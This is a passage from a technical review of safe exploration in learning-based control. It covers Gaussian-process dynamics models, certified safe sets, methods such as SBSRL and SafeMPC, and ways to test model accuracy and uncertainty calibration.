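3. Accept the plan only if all these sets lie within the limits and the last one lies inside the safe set.
4. Apply the first action and plan again. If no new plan is acceptable, continue with the previous one and hand over to the backup controller at its end.

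To explore, the planner chooses the acceptable plan with the largest sum of standard deviations along its centre line. If the confidence band for each state entry holds with probability 1 − δ, a system with n state entries stays within all its limits at all times with probability at least 1 − nδ.

The sets grow quickly on an unstable system. If the model x′ = 1.2x + u is off by at most 0.1 at each step, the set extends 0.1 to either side of the predicted state after one step, 0.54 after four and 2.6 after ten. Long plans therefore soon become unacceptable, even if the real system would carry them out safely.

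Lew and colleagues point out that some of this growth is an artefact of treating each step's error separately. Suppose x′ = x + ku, where k is a constant between 0.9 and 1.1. Applying u = 1 and then u = −1 returns the system to its starting state, whatever k is. But a planner that assumes the worst value of k separately at each step predicts that the system could end up anywhere within 0.2 of the start. Lew and colleagues therefore keep the unknown parameters fixed along each predicted trajectory, which gives smaller sets.

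Their method explores first and performs the task afterwards. The dynamics model is a known formula plus a weighted sum of neural network features. They train the network beforehand on data from many similar systems, such as robots carrying different loads, and update only the weights during the experiment:

1. Look for a plan that reaches the goal and keeps all limits for every set of weights in the confidence set. If there is one, run it and stop.
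2. Otherwise, look for plans of various lengths that keep the limits and return to the safe set, and run the most informative one.
3. Update the weights and start again.

This satisfies all limits jointly with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the goal is unreachable. The proof assumes that the features can represent the true dynamics, that the initial confidence set is correct, and that a known controller can keep the system in the safe set. The implementation's guarantee is slightly weaker than the proof's, because it estimates the predicted sets from 2,500 random samples and could miss extreme cases.

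In simulations from 2020, a three-joint arm whose links were lighter or heavier than expected had to move past two obstacles. In both cases it explored first and then reached the goal without breaking a limit. A version that ignored uncertainty about the dynamics went straight for the goal, broke the limits and never got there. The assumption about the safe set had little margin, since an even lighter arm would have drifted out of the set within a second. The same sampling technique computed a trajectory for a spacecraft model with 13 state variables in less than a second.

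### Guaranteed exploration without resets

Lew and colleagues do not prove that exploration will reduce the uncertainty. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, provide such a proof for a system that runs continuously and never returns to a fixed starting state. Their planner looks for a policy that

- keeps the limits and ends in the safe set under every plausible dynamics;
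- passes through a state-action pair with high uncertainty under at least one plausible dynamics.

The real system may never reach that uncertain pair. As with OPAX, the run is still informative, because a large departure from the plan reveals an error in the model.

The proof assumes bounded noise, a known bound on how far nearby trajectories can spread apart, and a safe set in which the system can move from any state to any other within a fixed time. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system always stays safe and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then the planner can certify every policy that is safe by some margin on the true system and is connected to the initially certified policies by a continuous path of safe policies.

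The planner cannot pursue very small uncertainties, because the real trajectory may miss the intended pair. It therefore looks for pairs whose uncertainty is at least

c + W(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)(c + η)

Here c is the uncertainty at which a measurement counts as informative, η is the noise limit, H is the planning horizon, L is the factor by which the dynamics can stretch distances in one step, and W is how fast the band's width can change from place to place. With c = η = 0.01, W = 1 and H = 20, the threshold is 0.19 for L = 0.9 and 1.16 for L = 1.1, so on a system that spreads trajectories apart, the guaranteed exploration may stop while the model is still quite uncertain.

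Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with noisy data and the two most common kernels, any method needs at least four times as many samples in the worst case to halve the tolerance.

SageDynX, a version for a specific task, explores only as far as the task requires. It always keeps a safe way back to the safe set, but normally continues without using it. The tests used a simulated race car with four state variables and a drone with six, with ten random seeds. SageDynX's total loss compared with a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that did not learn and one that explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps. Planning took about 32 milliseconds per control sequence on the car. The tests measured performance on the task, so the model may still have been inaccurate elsewhere.

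### Checking a policy on many sampled models

Computing a set that contains every plausible trajectory is difficult for flexible models. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead check each policy on a finite number of sampled models. Their method, SBSRL, works in separate runs:

1. Draw M possible dynamics functions from the GP prior.
2. Before each run, clip every function so that it stays within the current confidence bands.
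3. Find the policy with the highest reward on the mean model whose expected cost is below the limit, by some margin, on all M functions. The policy must also pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty.
4. Run it, refit the model and repeat until no policy meets that minimum.

If the highest-reward policy is already informative enough, the minimum information requirement has no effect. The method therefore doesn't need an uncertainty bonus, which would have to be tuned.

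The limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, so a single run may exceed it. SBSRL also assumes Gaussian noise, a system that can restart after each run, and enough prior knowledge to certify at least one safe policy. Under these assumptions, the expected cost stays below the limit in every run with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The proof requires at least one of the M functions to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. How many functions this takes depends on B, a known bound on the kernel norm of the dynamics. This norm measures how large and how irregular the dynamics are in terms of the kernel. With two state entries and δ = 0.05, the formula gives at least 160 functions for B = 2 and 24,000 for B = 3, before accounting for how close the best function has to be.

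That closeness is also hard to achieve. For runs of 100 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a safety margin of 1 requires a function within 0.000007 of the truth. Vignola and colleagues call their sample bound conservative and report that far fewer functions are enough in practice, so the evidence for the practical method comes from experiments.

In simulations with GP models, the tasks were to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart while keeping costs below a limit. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every run over five seeds and came close to the best possible reward. When the limit was applied only to the mean prediction, the system exceeded it on both tasks. Accounting for model uncertainty therefore helped keep the system within the limit, even with fewer samples than the theory requires.

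They also compared SBSRL with ActSafe, published by As, Sukhija and colleagues in 2025. ActSafe enforces the cost limit under the worst plausible dynamics. It first explores without a task, then pursues the reward. According to Vignola and colleagues, practical versions replace the worst-case search with heuristics and lose the original guarantee. On the pendulum, SBSRL learned the task faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five runs. Pure exploration may still produce a better model for other tasks, but the comparison did not test this.

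SBSRL was also tested on a real radio-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second, using an ensemble of neural networks instead of the GP. Starting from a policy trained on recorded data, it improved the reward and kept the collision cost within the limit over three seeds. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

### What must be known beforehand, and what can run in real time

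All these methods need some knowledge that the learner cannot safely collect for itself. For Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, this is a linear model good enough to design a stabilising controller, u = −Kx. They describe the system in continuous time as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + g(x)

where A and B are known, and a GP learns the correction g during the experiment. A Lyapunov function V(x), which grows with the distance from the operating point, provides the safety test. An action passes if V decreases even when the GP's prediction of g is wrong by the full width of its confidence band:

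∇V(x)·(Ax + Bu + μ(x)) + βσ(x)‖∇V(x)‖ + λV(x) ≤ 0

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, μ and σ are the GP's mean and standard deviation, β sets the width of the band and λ is the required rate of decrease. At each step, the controller considers only actions that pass the test and applies the one closest to the linear controller's action. Finding this action is a small optimisation problem with no long prediction, so it is quick to solve. The guarantee covers one step at a time, and extending it to a longer run requires the union bound. If no action passes, the optimisation relaxes the test, and the guarantee no longer applies.

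On a simulated process with three connected water tanks, the controller kept all levels between the limits of 45 and 87 per cent for about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety test, one level fell to 44.8 per cent. The process needed a new action every second, but the full GP took 66.5 seconds with only 200 data points, probably mostly to fit its hyperparameters. A sparse GP, which summarises the data with a few representative points, took about 0.03 seconds with 20 points, but its RMSE was about 10 per cent higher.

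A sparse GP may also underestimate uncertainty. With 20 representative points, its 95 per cent intervals contained 94.5 per cent of the test data across all three tanks, but only 83.5 per cent for the second tank. On a smaller benchmark, the sparse GP's intervals contained 5 per cent of the test data, compared with 90 per cent for the full GP. A safety test based on such intervals would classify dangerous actions as safe.

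Jagdt and colleagues address this problem by including the approximation error in the confidence band. They replace the squared-exponential kernel with a finite sum of sine and cosine waves on a fixed grid of frequencies, and bound how much the missing frequencies could contribute. The computation needed to add a data point then grows with the square of the number of waves and doesn't depend on the number of data points.

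They tested this version of SafeMPC on a simulated inverted pendulum, with plans of four steps, or 0.2 seconds. The approximate and full GPs gathered about the same amount of information, and both kept the pendulum within its limits. Planning time with the approximate GP hardly depended on the number of data points, so it was faster on large datasets. In these runs they trained the GP beforehand and did not update it, so the comparison gives little evidence about how the safe set grows.

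Like SBSRL, this method requires a bound B on the kernel norm, here for the part of the dynamics missing from the nominal model. The confidence band extends at least B posterior standard deviations on each side, and Jagdt and colleagues used B = 20. They estimated the bound from noise-free samples of the model's error, which an experimenter would not normally have. Their nominal model also had a mass within 1 per cent of the true value. The band can still fail if the kernel does not suit the system.

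### Which data the limits leave out

As a model improves, the safe set usually grows quickly at first and then levels off. Tonini and colleagues measured this on a simulated system with two state variables, adding 300 data points per round. The table shows results from some of the 12 rounds.

| Round | Training points | Size of the safe set | RMSE | Test points inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
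| 1 | 100 | 3,993 | 1.11 | 37% |
| 3 | 700 | 3,900 | 1.11 | 37% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,958 | 0.23 | 100% |
| 7 | 1,900 | 5,095 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 12 | 3,400 | 5,098 | 0.03 | 100% |

Most of the safe set's growth came in round 4, when the model error fell sharply. Reducing the error by another factor of eight enlarged the set by less than 3 per cent. By then, the limits on the state and the input probably mattered more than model error, as they do near 5 in the example x′ = 1.2x + u.

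The system broke no limits in the 12 rounds. In the first three, however, the 95 per cent intervals contained only 37 per cent of the test points, so the safety test relied on intervals that were much too narrow. The lack of violations in those rounds is therefore weak evidence that the method is safe. Tonini and colleagues recommend checking the intervals regularly and widening them if necessary.

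Stricter limits leave larger gaps in the data. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) measured this effect with a simulated point moving in a plane. For each experiment, the learner chose two directions of acceleration, and a fixed controller then brought the point back. The point had to stay inside a square and end near its start, each with a required probability. The learner predicted these two probabilities for every pair of directions using kernel ridge regression, whose predictions have the same form as the mean of a GP.

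The learner started from one pair known to be safe and always chose the most uncertain pair among those that its confidence bounds certified as safe. The table gives the errors for 1,000 random pairs after 1,000 rounds.

| Required probability of staying safe and of returning | Mean squared error for staying safe | Mean squared error for returning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
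| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| No requirement | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A mean squared error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, equivalent to predicting zero when the true value is 0.84. This is probably close to what happened, because the regression defaults to zero, meaning unsafe, for pairs unlike any already tried. The error is on the cautious side, but the model does not distinguish harmless untried actions from dangerous ones. The procedure took less than 32 minutes. Its proof requires the number of repeat runs per pair to grow faster than the number of pairs, which is easier to achieve in simulation than on a physical machine.

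The limits also affect which actions the data contain. Near the edge of the safe set, the backup controller or safety test often sets the action, so most actions recorded there push the system back towards the middle. If the state fully determines the action, as with the earlier rule u = −0.5x, the learner cannot separate their effects. Tonini and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming they already know the effect of the input. Without that knowledge, the learner needs some variation in the actions near the edge, within the limits.

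### When exploration stalls

Exploration can stop early when the confidence band is too wide. Suppose the model of x′ = 1.2x + u has a standard deviation of 0.05, and ignore noise. With a band of two standard deviations, the largest error is 0.1 and the safe set reaches 4.5. With ten standard deviations, the safe set reaches only 2.5, and with 20 there is no safe set. To reach 4.5 with a band of 20 standard deviations, the learner would have to reduce the standard deviation to 0.005, which takes about 100 times as many measurements at any given point.

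Exploration also slows where the true probability of staying safe is close to the required one. Suppose the required probability is 0.9. If the true probability is 0.99, the learner can certify an action once its uncertainty about that probability is below 0.09, but if the true probability is 0.91, the uncertainty has to be below 0.01. Brogat-Motte and colleagues describe such regions as bottlenecks that can stop exploration altogether, even if there are safer actions beyond them.

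The remedy depends on what is holding the safe set back:

- If the uncertainty just outside the safe set is still falling, more measurements near the edge may be enough.
- If it has levelled off because of noise, the experimenter needs better sensors or many more repeats.
- If the band is wide because the norm bound is a cautious guess, a better nominal model can help, since it leaves a smaller correction for the GP to learn. Simply reducing the bound makes the set grow faster but may invalidate the guarantee.

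None of these remedies helps if a dangerous region separates two safe ones. A motor may run safely below and above its resonant speed but shake itself apart at that speed. A learner that starts at low speed and extends its safe set in small steps will stop below the resonance. Prajapat and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both exclude such separate regions from their guarantees. To collect data in the second safe region, the experimenter has to supply a safe starting point there or a tested way of crossing the gap.

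## Testing the fitted model and its stated uncertainty

A safety limit or a short-sighted planner can leave gaps in the training data, and the experimenter cannot detect them from the model's fit to that data. Finding them requires test data from outside the training runs and suitable measures of error.

### The tests and their formulas

The simplest test is the one-step RMSE over the region of interest:

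√( (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ′ − μ(zᵢ)‖² )

Here z₁, …, z_N are test state-action pairs spread over the region, μ(zᵢ) is the predicted next state and xᵢ′ is the next state the system reached. Angles and velocities have different units, so it is better to compute the error separately for each state entry and divide it by the standard deviation of that entry's change per step. A result near 1 then means the model does no better than predicting the same change everywhere. If the test readings contain noise, even a perfect model has an RMSE equal to the noise standard deviation.

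The many-step test starts the model at a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions and compares the forecast with the real trajectory. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) scales the state entries to a common range and reports the mean squared error separately for each step ahead. A plot of these values is more informative than a single average. The error can grow exponentially if the dynamics stretch differences between states, according to the earlier bound on accumulated error. Exponential growth is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while a curve that flattens indicates that the errors die out.

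The third test, the average predictive log-likelihood, scores the prediction and its uncertainty together:

(1/N) Σ [ −½ log(2πsᵢ²) − (yᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2sᵢ²) ]

The Gaussian log predictive density scores one state entry from its reading yᵢ, prediction μᵢ and predictive variance sᵢ² = v(zᵢ) + σ². An error of 0.3 scores −0.2 if sᵢ is 0.3, −1.0 if sᵢ is 1 and −3.1 if sᵢ is 0.1. Overconfidence therefore lowers the score much more than caution does.

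The fourth test measures the share of readings that fall inside the stated intervals. For 95 per cent intervals, μᵢ ± 1.96sᵢ, this share should be close to 95 per cent. With 100 independent test points, chance alone moves this share by about 2 percentage points. Points from one trajectory are not independent, so it is safer to compute the share for each trajectory and look at the spread across trajectories.

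The overall share of test points that fall inside their intervals can be right even if the intervals are too wide in one part of the region and too narrow in another. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process surrogate modeling for regression problems in physics* (2024) distinguishes this global property, quantile calibration, from stricter local ones. Under variance calibration, for example, predictions with the same stated variance must have an average squared error equal to that variance. Local calibration can be checked by grouping the test points by stated variance or by region and computing the share inside their intervals for each group.

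The last test is to run a controller built on the model. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues compared likelihood with control performance for 1,000 neural network models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 of a running robot. Models with a higher likelihood on expert trajectories tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data from the whole state space had no clear relationship with reward. The researchers also adjusted the last layer of one model to make control worse, and the reward fell from 176 to 98 even though the likelihood on validation data slightly improved. A small error at a critical moment can therefore make control much worse without lowering the average likelihood. Good control is also little evidence that the model is accurate in states the controller never visits.

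### Getting test data when states cannot be set

A tester can place a simulated system in any state, but test data from a real machine have to come from trajectories, preferably under several policies not used to collect the training data. The test set could include a slow sweep, random inputs with a different hold time, steps between operating points and runs from other starting states. The tester should hold back whole trajectories rather than individual samples, because a randomly chosen sample usually has a near-copy in the training data.

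Such trajectories still visit some places much more than others. To correct for this, the tester can divide the region into cells, average the squared error within each cell, and then average over the cells. Suppose 910 of 1,000 test points lie in one cell, where the typical error is 0.1, and nine other cells have 10 points each, with a typical error of 0.5. The ordinary RMSE is 0.18, but the cell-weighted RMSE is 0.48. Empty cells have no measured error, so the tester should report how many there are.

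### Testing on data from the training policy

The most common mistake is to test the model on new data collected with the same policy as the training data, which leaves the same gaps in both datasets.

We add a soft stop to the earlier system, x′ = 0.9x + u with noise of standard deviation 0.1. When x is above 5, a spring lowers the next state by 0.5(x − 5). The learner collects 1,000 steps, drawing each input uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The state almost never passes 5, so a linear model fitted to the data has coefficients very close to 0.9 and 1. The table compares a fresh run of random inputs with a 50-step run that starts at zero and holds the input at 1.

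| Test | New random inputs | Input held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step RMSE | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Readings inside the 95% intervals | 95% | 17% |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.9 | −6.4 |
| Forecast error after 50 steps | 0.23 | 4.1 |

Under random inputs, the model's errors are no larger than the noise, but under the constant input, the real state settles at about 5.8 while the forecast approaches 10. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel would probably make a similar mistake at first, because data from a straight line make the estimated length scale very long.

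Lambert and colleagues found the same pattern with the pole on a cart. When they trained 50 models on data from a task-seeking policy, the models' error on a grid covering the state space soon grew, even as their fit to the policy's own data improved. *Live in the Moment* (2022) derives a bound on the loss in control performance that includes the model's average error under the current policy's distribution of state-action pairs. A test result therefore applies to the policy that generated the test data, and the model needs to be tested again when the controller changes.

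### Why coverage does not settle accuracy

Counting visited cells is quicker than testing the model, but the model can still predict poorly in parts of a visited cell. Suppose each cell is two length scales wide and has one measurement at its centre, with the same kernel and noise settings as the earlier one-measurement example. Coverage is then 100 per cent, but about 35 per cent of the prior variance remains at the borders between cells.

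A count of visited cells may also leave out the actions. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues counted cells of the state space, but they tested their models at random combinations of state and input. A policy can visit many states while trying few different actions in each. This may partly explain why, on their running robot, the one-step rule covered more of the region than the binary sequence but produced a model with slightly larger error. Two models trained on identical data can also differ in accuracy if one has worse hyperparameters.

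### How exploration corrupts its own guide

An exploring learner uses its model's variance to choose where to go next, and that variance depends on hyperparameters fitted to data from the states it has already visited. Suppose a pendulum has swung only within 0.3 radians of its lowest point. In that range, the sine in the gravity term differs from a straight line by at most 0.0045, probably less than the noise, so the data favour a long length scale. The same straight line would give 3.14 at the upright position, where the sine is zero.

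Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, describe how a Gaussian process (GP) can understate its uncertainty in Bayesian optimization, which uses the GP to search for the maximum of an unknown function. A GP with a standard kernel assumes a similar rate of change everywhere, so data from a small area determine the length scale for the whole space. In their example, the function is almost straight except for one bump. After fitting, the model gave most of the probability to length scales much longer than the true one, even though the prior favoured short ones. Its intervals of two standard deviations did not contain the function, even when the predictions were averaged over the plausible length scales.

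The effect on the variance is large. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, take a single measurement and a second point at distance 1 from it. If the model assumes a length scale of 2, it gives a standard deviation of

√(1 − exp(−1/4)/1.01) = 0.48

With the true length scale of 0.5, the exponent is −4 and the standard deviation is 0.99. The model's prediction is also wrong, because it is 87 per cent of the reading when it should be 13 per cent. The typical error is therefore 1.24, and the model's 95 per cent interval contains the true value only 55 per cent of the time.

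This error affects where the learner measures next. At distance 1, it computes an information gain of 1.59 nats when the correct value is 2.30, so it may prefer to measure elsewhere. If it next measures at distance 4, its standard deviation halfway between the two measurements is 0.60, when the correct value is 1.00. Measurements this far apart are almost unrelated under either length scale, so they provide little evidence about which is right. The learner can therefore miss whole features of the dynamics and still report low uncertainty.

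Safety margins fail for the same reason. Suppose a planner accepts a point at distance 1 if the prediction plus two standard deviations just meets the limit. This margin is meant to leave a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, but the actual chance, averaged over the possible readings, is 22 per cent.

A length scale that is too short causes the opposite problem. The learner keeps exploring places it could already predict, and a safe planner may reject harmless actions. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) gives a bound on the total information available that grows as 1/ℓᵈ, where ℓ is the length scale and d is the number of inputs. For a pendulum with three inputs, halving the length scale multiplies this bound by eight.

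### Confidence bounds with unknown hyperparameters

In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) keep the usual prediction but widen its error band. They find a range of length scales that contains the true ones with a chosen probability, then use the standard deviation given by the shortest length scales in that range. In the example above, this replaces a standard deviation of 0.48 with 0.99 and raises the share of true values inside the 95 per cent interval from 55 to 88 per cent. The share stays below 95 per cent because the prediction still uses the wrong length scale. Their theorem therefore adds an allowance for errors in the prediction, which can make the band very wide.

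The tests of the method used standard datasets and left out the theorem's extra factors. The band extended √2 standard deviations on each side, so about 16 per cent of readings would fall outside it if the GP were calibrated. The table gives the observed percentages.

| Data | Training points | Ordinary GP | Averaging over hyperparameters | Shortest plausible length scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
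| House prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| House prices | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | Not computed | 1% |

The wider band always had the fewest misses, but it was sometimes too wide, missing only 1 per cent of points. On the robot arm, the ordinary GP hardly improved with 10,000 points, so a shortage of data was probably not the only cause of its failure. The training and test points were random draws from the same dataset, so the test does not cover errors in unexplored regions.

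Capone, Lederer and Hirche came closer to that situation in a simulated control test. They trained GPs for a one-link arm on 10 points from a weak sinusoidal input, then ran 100 simulations from random starting states. Their controller pushed harder where the model was less certain. It achieved the required tracking error with the wider band, but not with the ordinary GP or the averaged one.

Even with correct hyperparameters, the multiplier on the standard deviation can be too small. The confidence theorem that Vignola and colleagues use has the factor

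β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + log(n/δ)))

where B bounds the kernel norm of the dynamics, γ is the most information that the data could contain, n is the number of state entries and δ is the allowed failure probability. With B = 2, γ = 20, n = 2 and δ = 0.05, β is 9. Many practical implementations replace it by a constant. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists published examples that use 2, 3 or 4.

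The same paper tested the constant 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, giving the GP the correct length scale. Each dataset had 100 points between 0 and 1, but the band had to contain the function everywhere between −2 and 2. On average, it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions, so it failed often for some functions and rarely for others. In another test, SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes parameters under a safety limit, broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with the same constant.

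Using the proper factor solves this problem only if B is valid. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive B from what they know about a machine. They propose a safety test that uses only a limit L on how fast the safety value can change and a limit E on the noise. After a reading y at one point, the value at distance d is at least y − E − Ld. If the reading is 2 above the danger level, E is 0.1 and L is 1, every point within 1.9 is safe, whatever the GP predicts. They use the GP only to choose among the safe points. An engineer may be able to get L from physics or a detailed simulation, but the guarantee fails if L is too small.

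Others estimate B from the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that the norm of the fitted function underestimates B, so it deliberately overestimates B and gives a proof of safety. Newer bounds can also be tighter. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared its bound with two earlier ones in a safe-control benchmark. With little data, one of the earlier bounds had a success rate up to 1.1 per cent higher, but with more data the new bound did best.

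### Noise, sensors and contact

An ordinary GP fits a single noise variance even if the noise varies across the region. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.1 in one half of the region and 0.5 in the other. The fitted standard deviation will be near 0.36, and the 95 per cent intervals will contain all the readings in the quiet half and 84 per cent in the noisy half. Overall, they will contain 92 per cent, which is close enough to 95 that a check of the overall share alone could miss the problem.

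Noise that varies from place to place also misleads an exploration method that scores places by total uncertainty. *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration* (Lines, 2019) points out that PILCO cannot distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from noise, so it might seek out noise. In simulations, however, PILCO tended to choose policies with a high proportion of epistemic uncertainty when it was learning efficiently.

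The experimenter can separate noise from model error by repeating a short input sequence several times from the same resting state. The spread between runs comes from noise, and the gap between their average and the prediction comes mainly from the model. If repeats are impractical, the trend in the prediction errors can help. Eren and Oztop divide the input space into boxes and fit a line to the recent average errors in each. A high error that has stopped falling suggests noise, although a kernel that does not suit the system can produce the same pattern.

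Noisy state measurements cause a different error, because the model uses them as inputs. In x′ = 0.9x + u with random inputs, the state's variance is 1.75. If the sensor adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, least squares gives a state coefficient of

0.9 × 1.75/(1.75 + 0.25) = 0.79

A long forecast will reveal the bias, but a one-step test with the same sensor and policy will not, because 0.79 is the best coefficient for predicting from those noisy readings. From x = 5 with no input, the model predicts 0.5 after ten steps, while the true state is 1.7. An estimate that changes with the strength of the signal is another sign of bias. With binary random inputs, the state's variance is 5.3 and the estimate rises to 0.86. Some GP methods account for noisy inputs, and a better sensor or stronger excitation also reduces the bias.

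Contact produces abrupt changes that a squared-exponential kernel cannot capture. A long length scale blurs the change, and a short one requires much more data everywhere else. The problem shows up as a group of errors in the same direction on one side of a boundary, like those above 5 in the soft-stop example. If the boundary is known, a simple remedy is to fit a separate model on each side.

### Remedies and their evidence

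The first batch of data should be spread out, for example by using random inputs of several strengths and hold times. In a demonstration by Capone, Lederer and Hirche, an ordinary GP's error band was accurate only once the data covered the input space well enough. The batch should also include some measurements close together, because the Fisher information about the length scale peaks when measurements are about half a length scale apart. Many studies start with a random batch, but the ones described here do not isolate its effect on the hyperparameters.

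A prior that favours short length scales may not be strong enough, as the bump example showed. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead shrink the length scale gradually as data accumulate, and prove that the search then finds the maximum. Ziomek and colleagues object that the shrinking never stops, which leads to too much exploration. Their method keeps several length scales in use, adds shorter ones over time and drops those that perform worse than their theoretical bounds allow. It did better than gradual shrinking, maximum likelihood and averaging over hyperparameters on a mix of artificial and real problems. All these tests involved optimizing static functions. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns that such schemes may sample unsafe inputs, so they do not replace a safety test.

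Fixing the hyperparameters stops a narrow run of new data from changing them and matches the assumptions of most confidence theorems. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the typical procedure as fitting the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood and then holding them fixed while computing the bounds. Fixing them helps only if the initial fit used representative data. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites safety violations due to wrong hyperparameters and notes that it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

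Taking some actions at random throughout the experiment provides data that the model did not select. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how such randomness can also be used to correct the average error on actively chosen points. Suppose a learner takes 90 per cent of its data from the harder half of a region, where the mean squared error is 1, and 10 per cent from the easier half, where it is 0.1. The plain average is 0.91, but the average over the region is 0.55. Weighting each point by its half's share of the region divided by that half's share of the data, here 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1, gives the correct 0.55. The correction requires every candidate to have some chance of selection, which a learner can ensure by sometimes choosing uniformly at random.

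On a dynamical system, the learner can randomise only its actions, and the states that follow are still unevenly distributed. Random actions may also be unsafe. Farquhar and colleagues found that training with the weights helped linear regression but could harm neural networks, in which each data point mostly affects the function nearby. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that active selection makes the measured error too high, while overfitting makes it too low, so removing one bias can expose the other. A GP's predictions are also local, so weighting probably matters less for them than for the GP's hyperparameters, which all the data share.

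If the intervals still fail the tests, the experimenter can recalibrate them. The simplest method multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, chosen so that the intervals contain the right share of points in a separate dataset. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) instead trains a second GP only for the intervals, which gave narrower intervals than other methods at similar calibration. Neither method can correct the intervals in regions missing from both the training and calibration data.

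The most direct protection is a test trajectory from a different policy, recorded early and kept out of every fit. After each round, the experimenter can compute the model's errors on this trajectory and the share of its points that fall inside the model's intervals. If these results lead to a change in the kernel or the exploration policy, the trajectory is no longer independent of the model, and the final test needs a new one.
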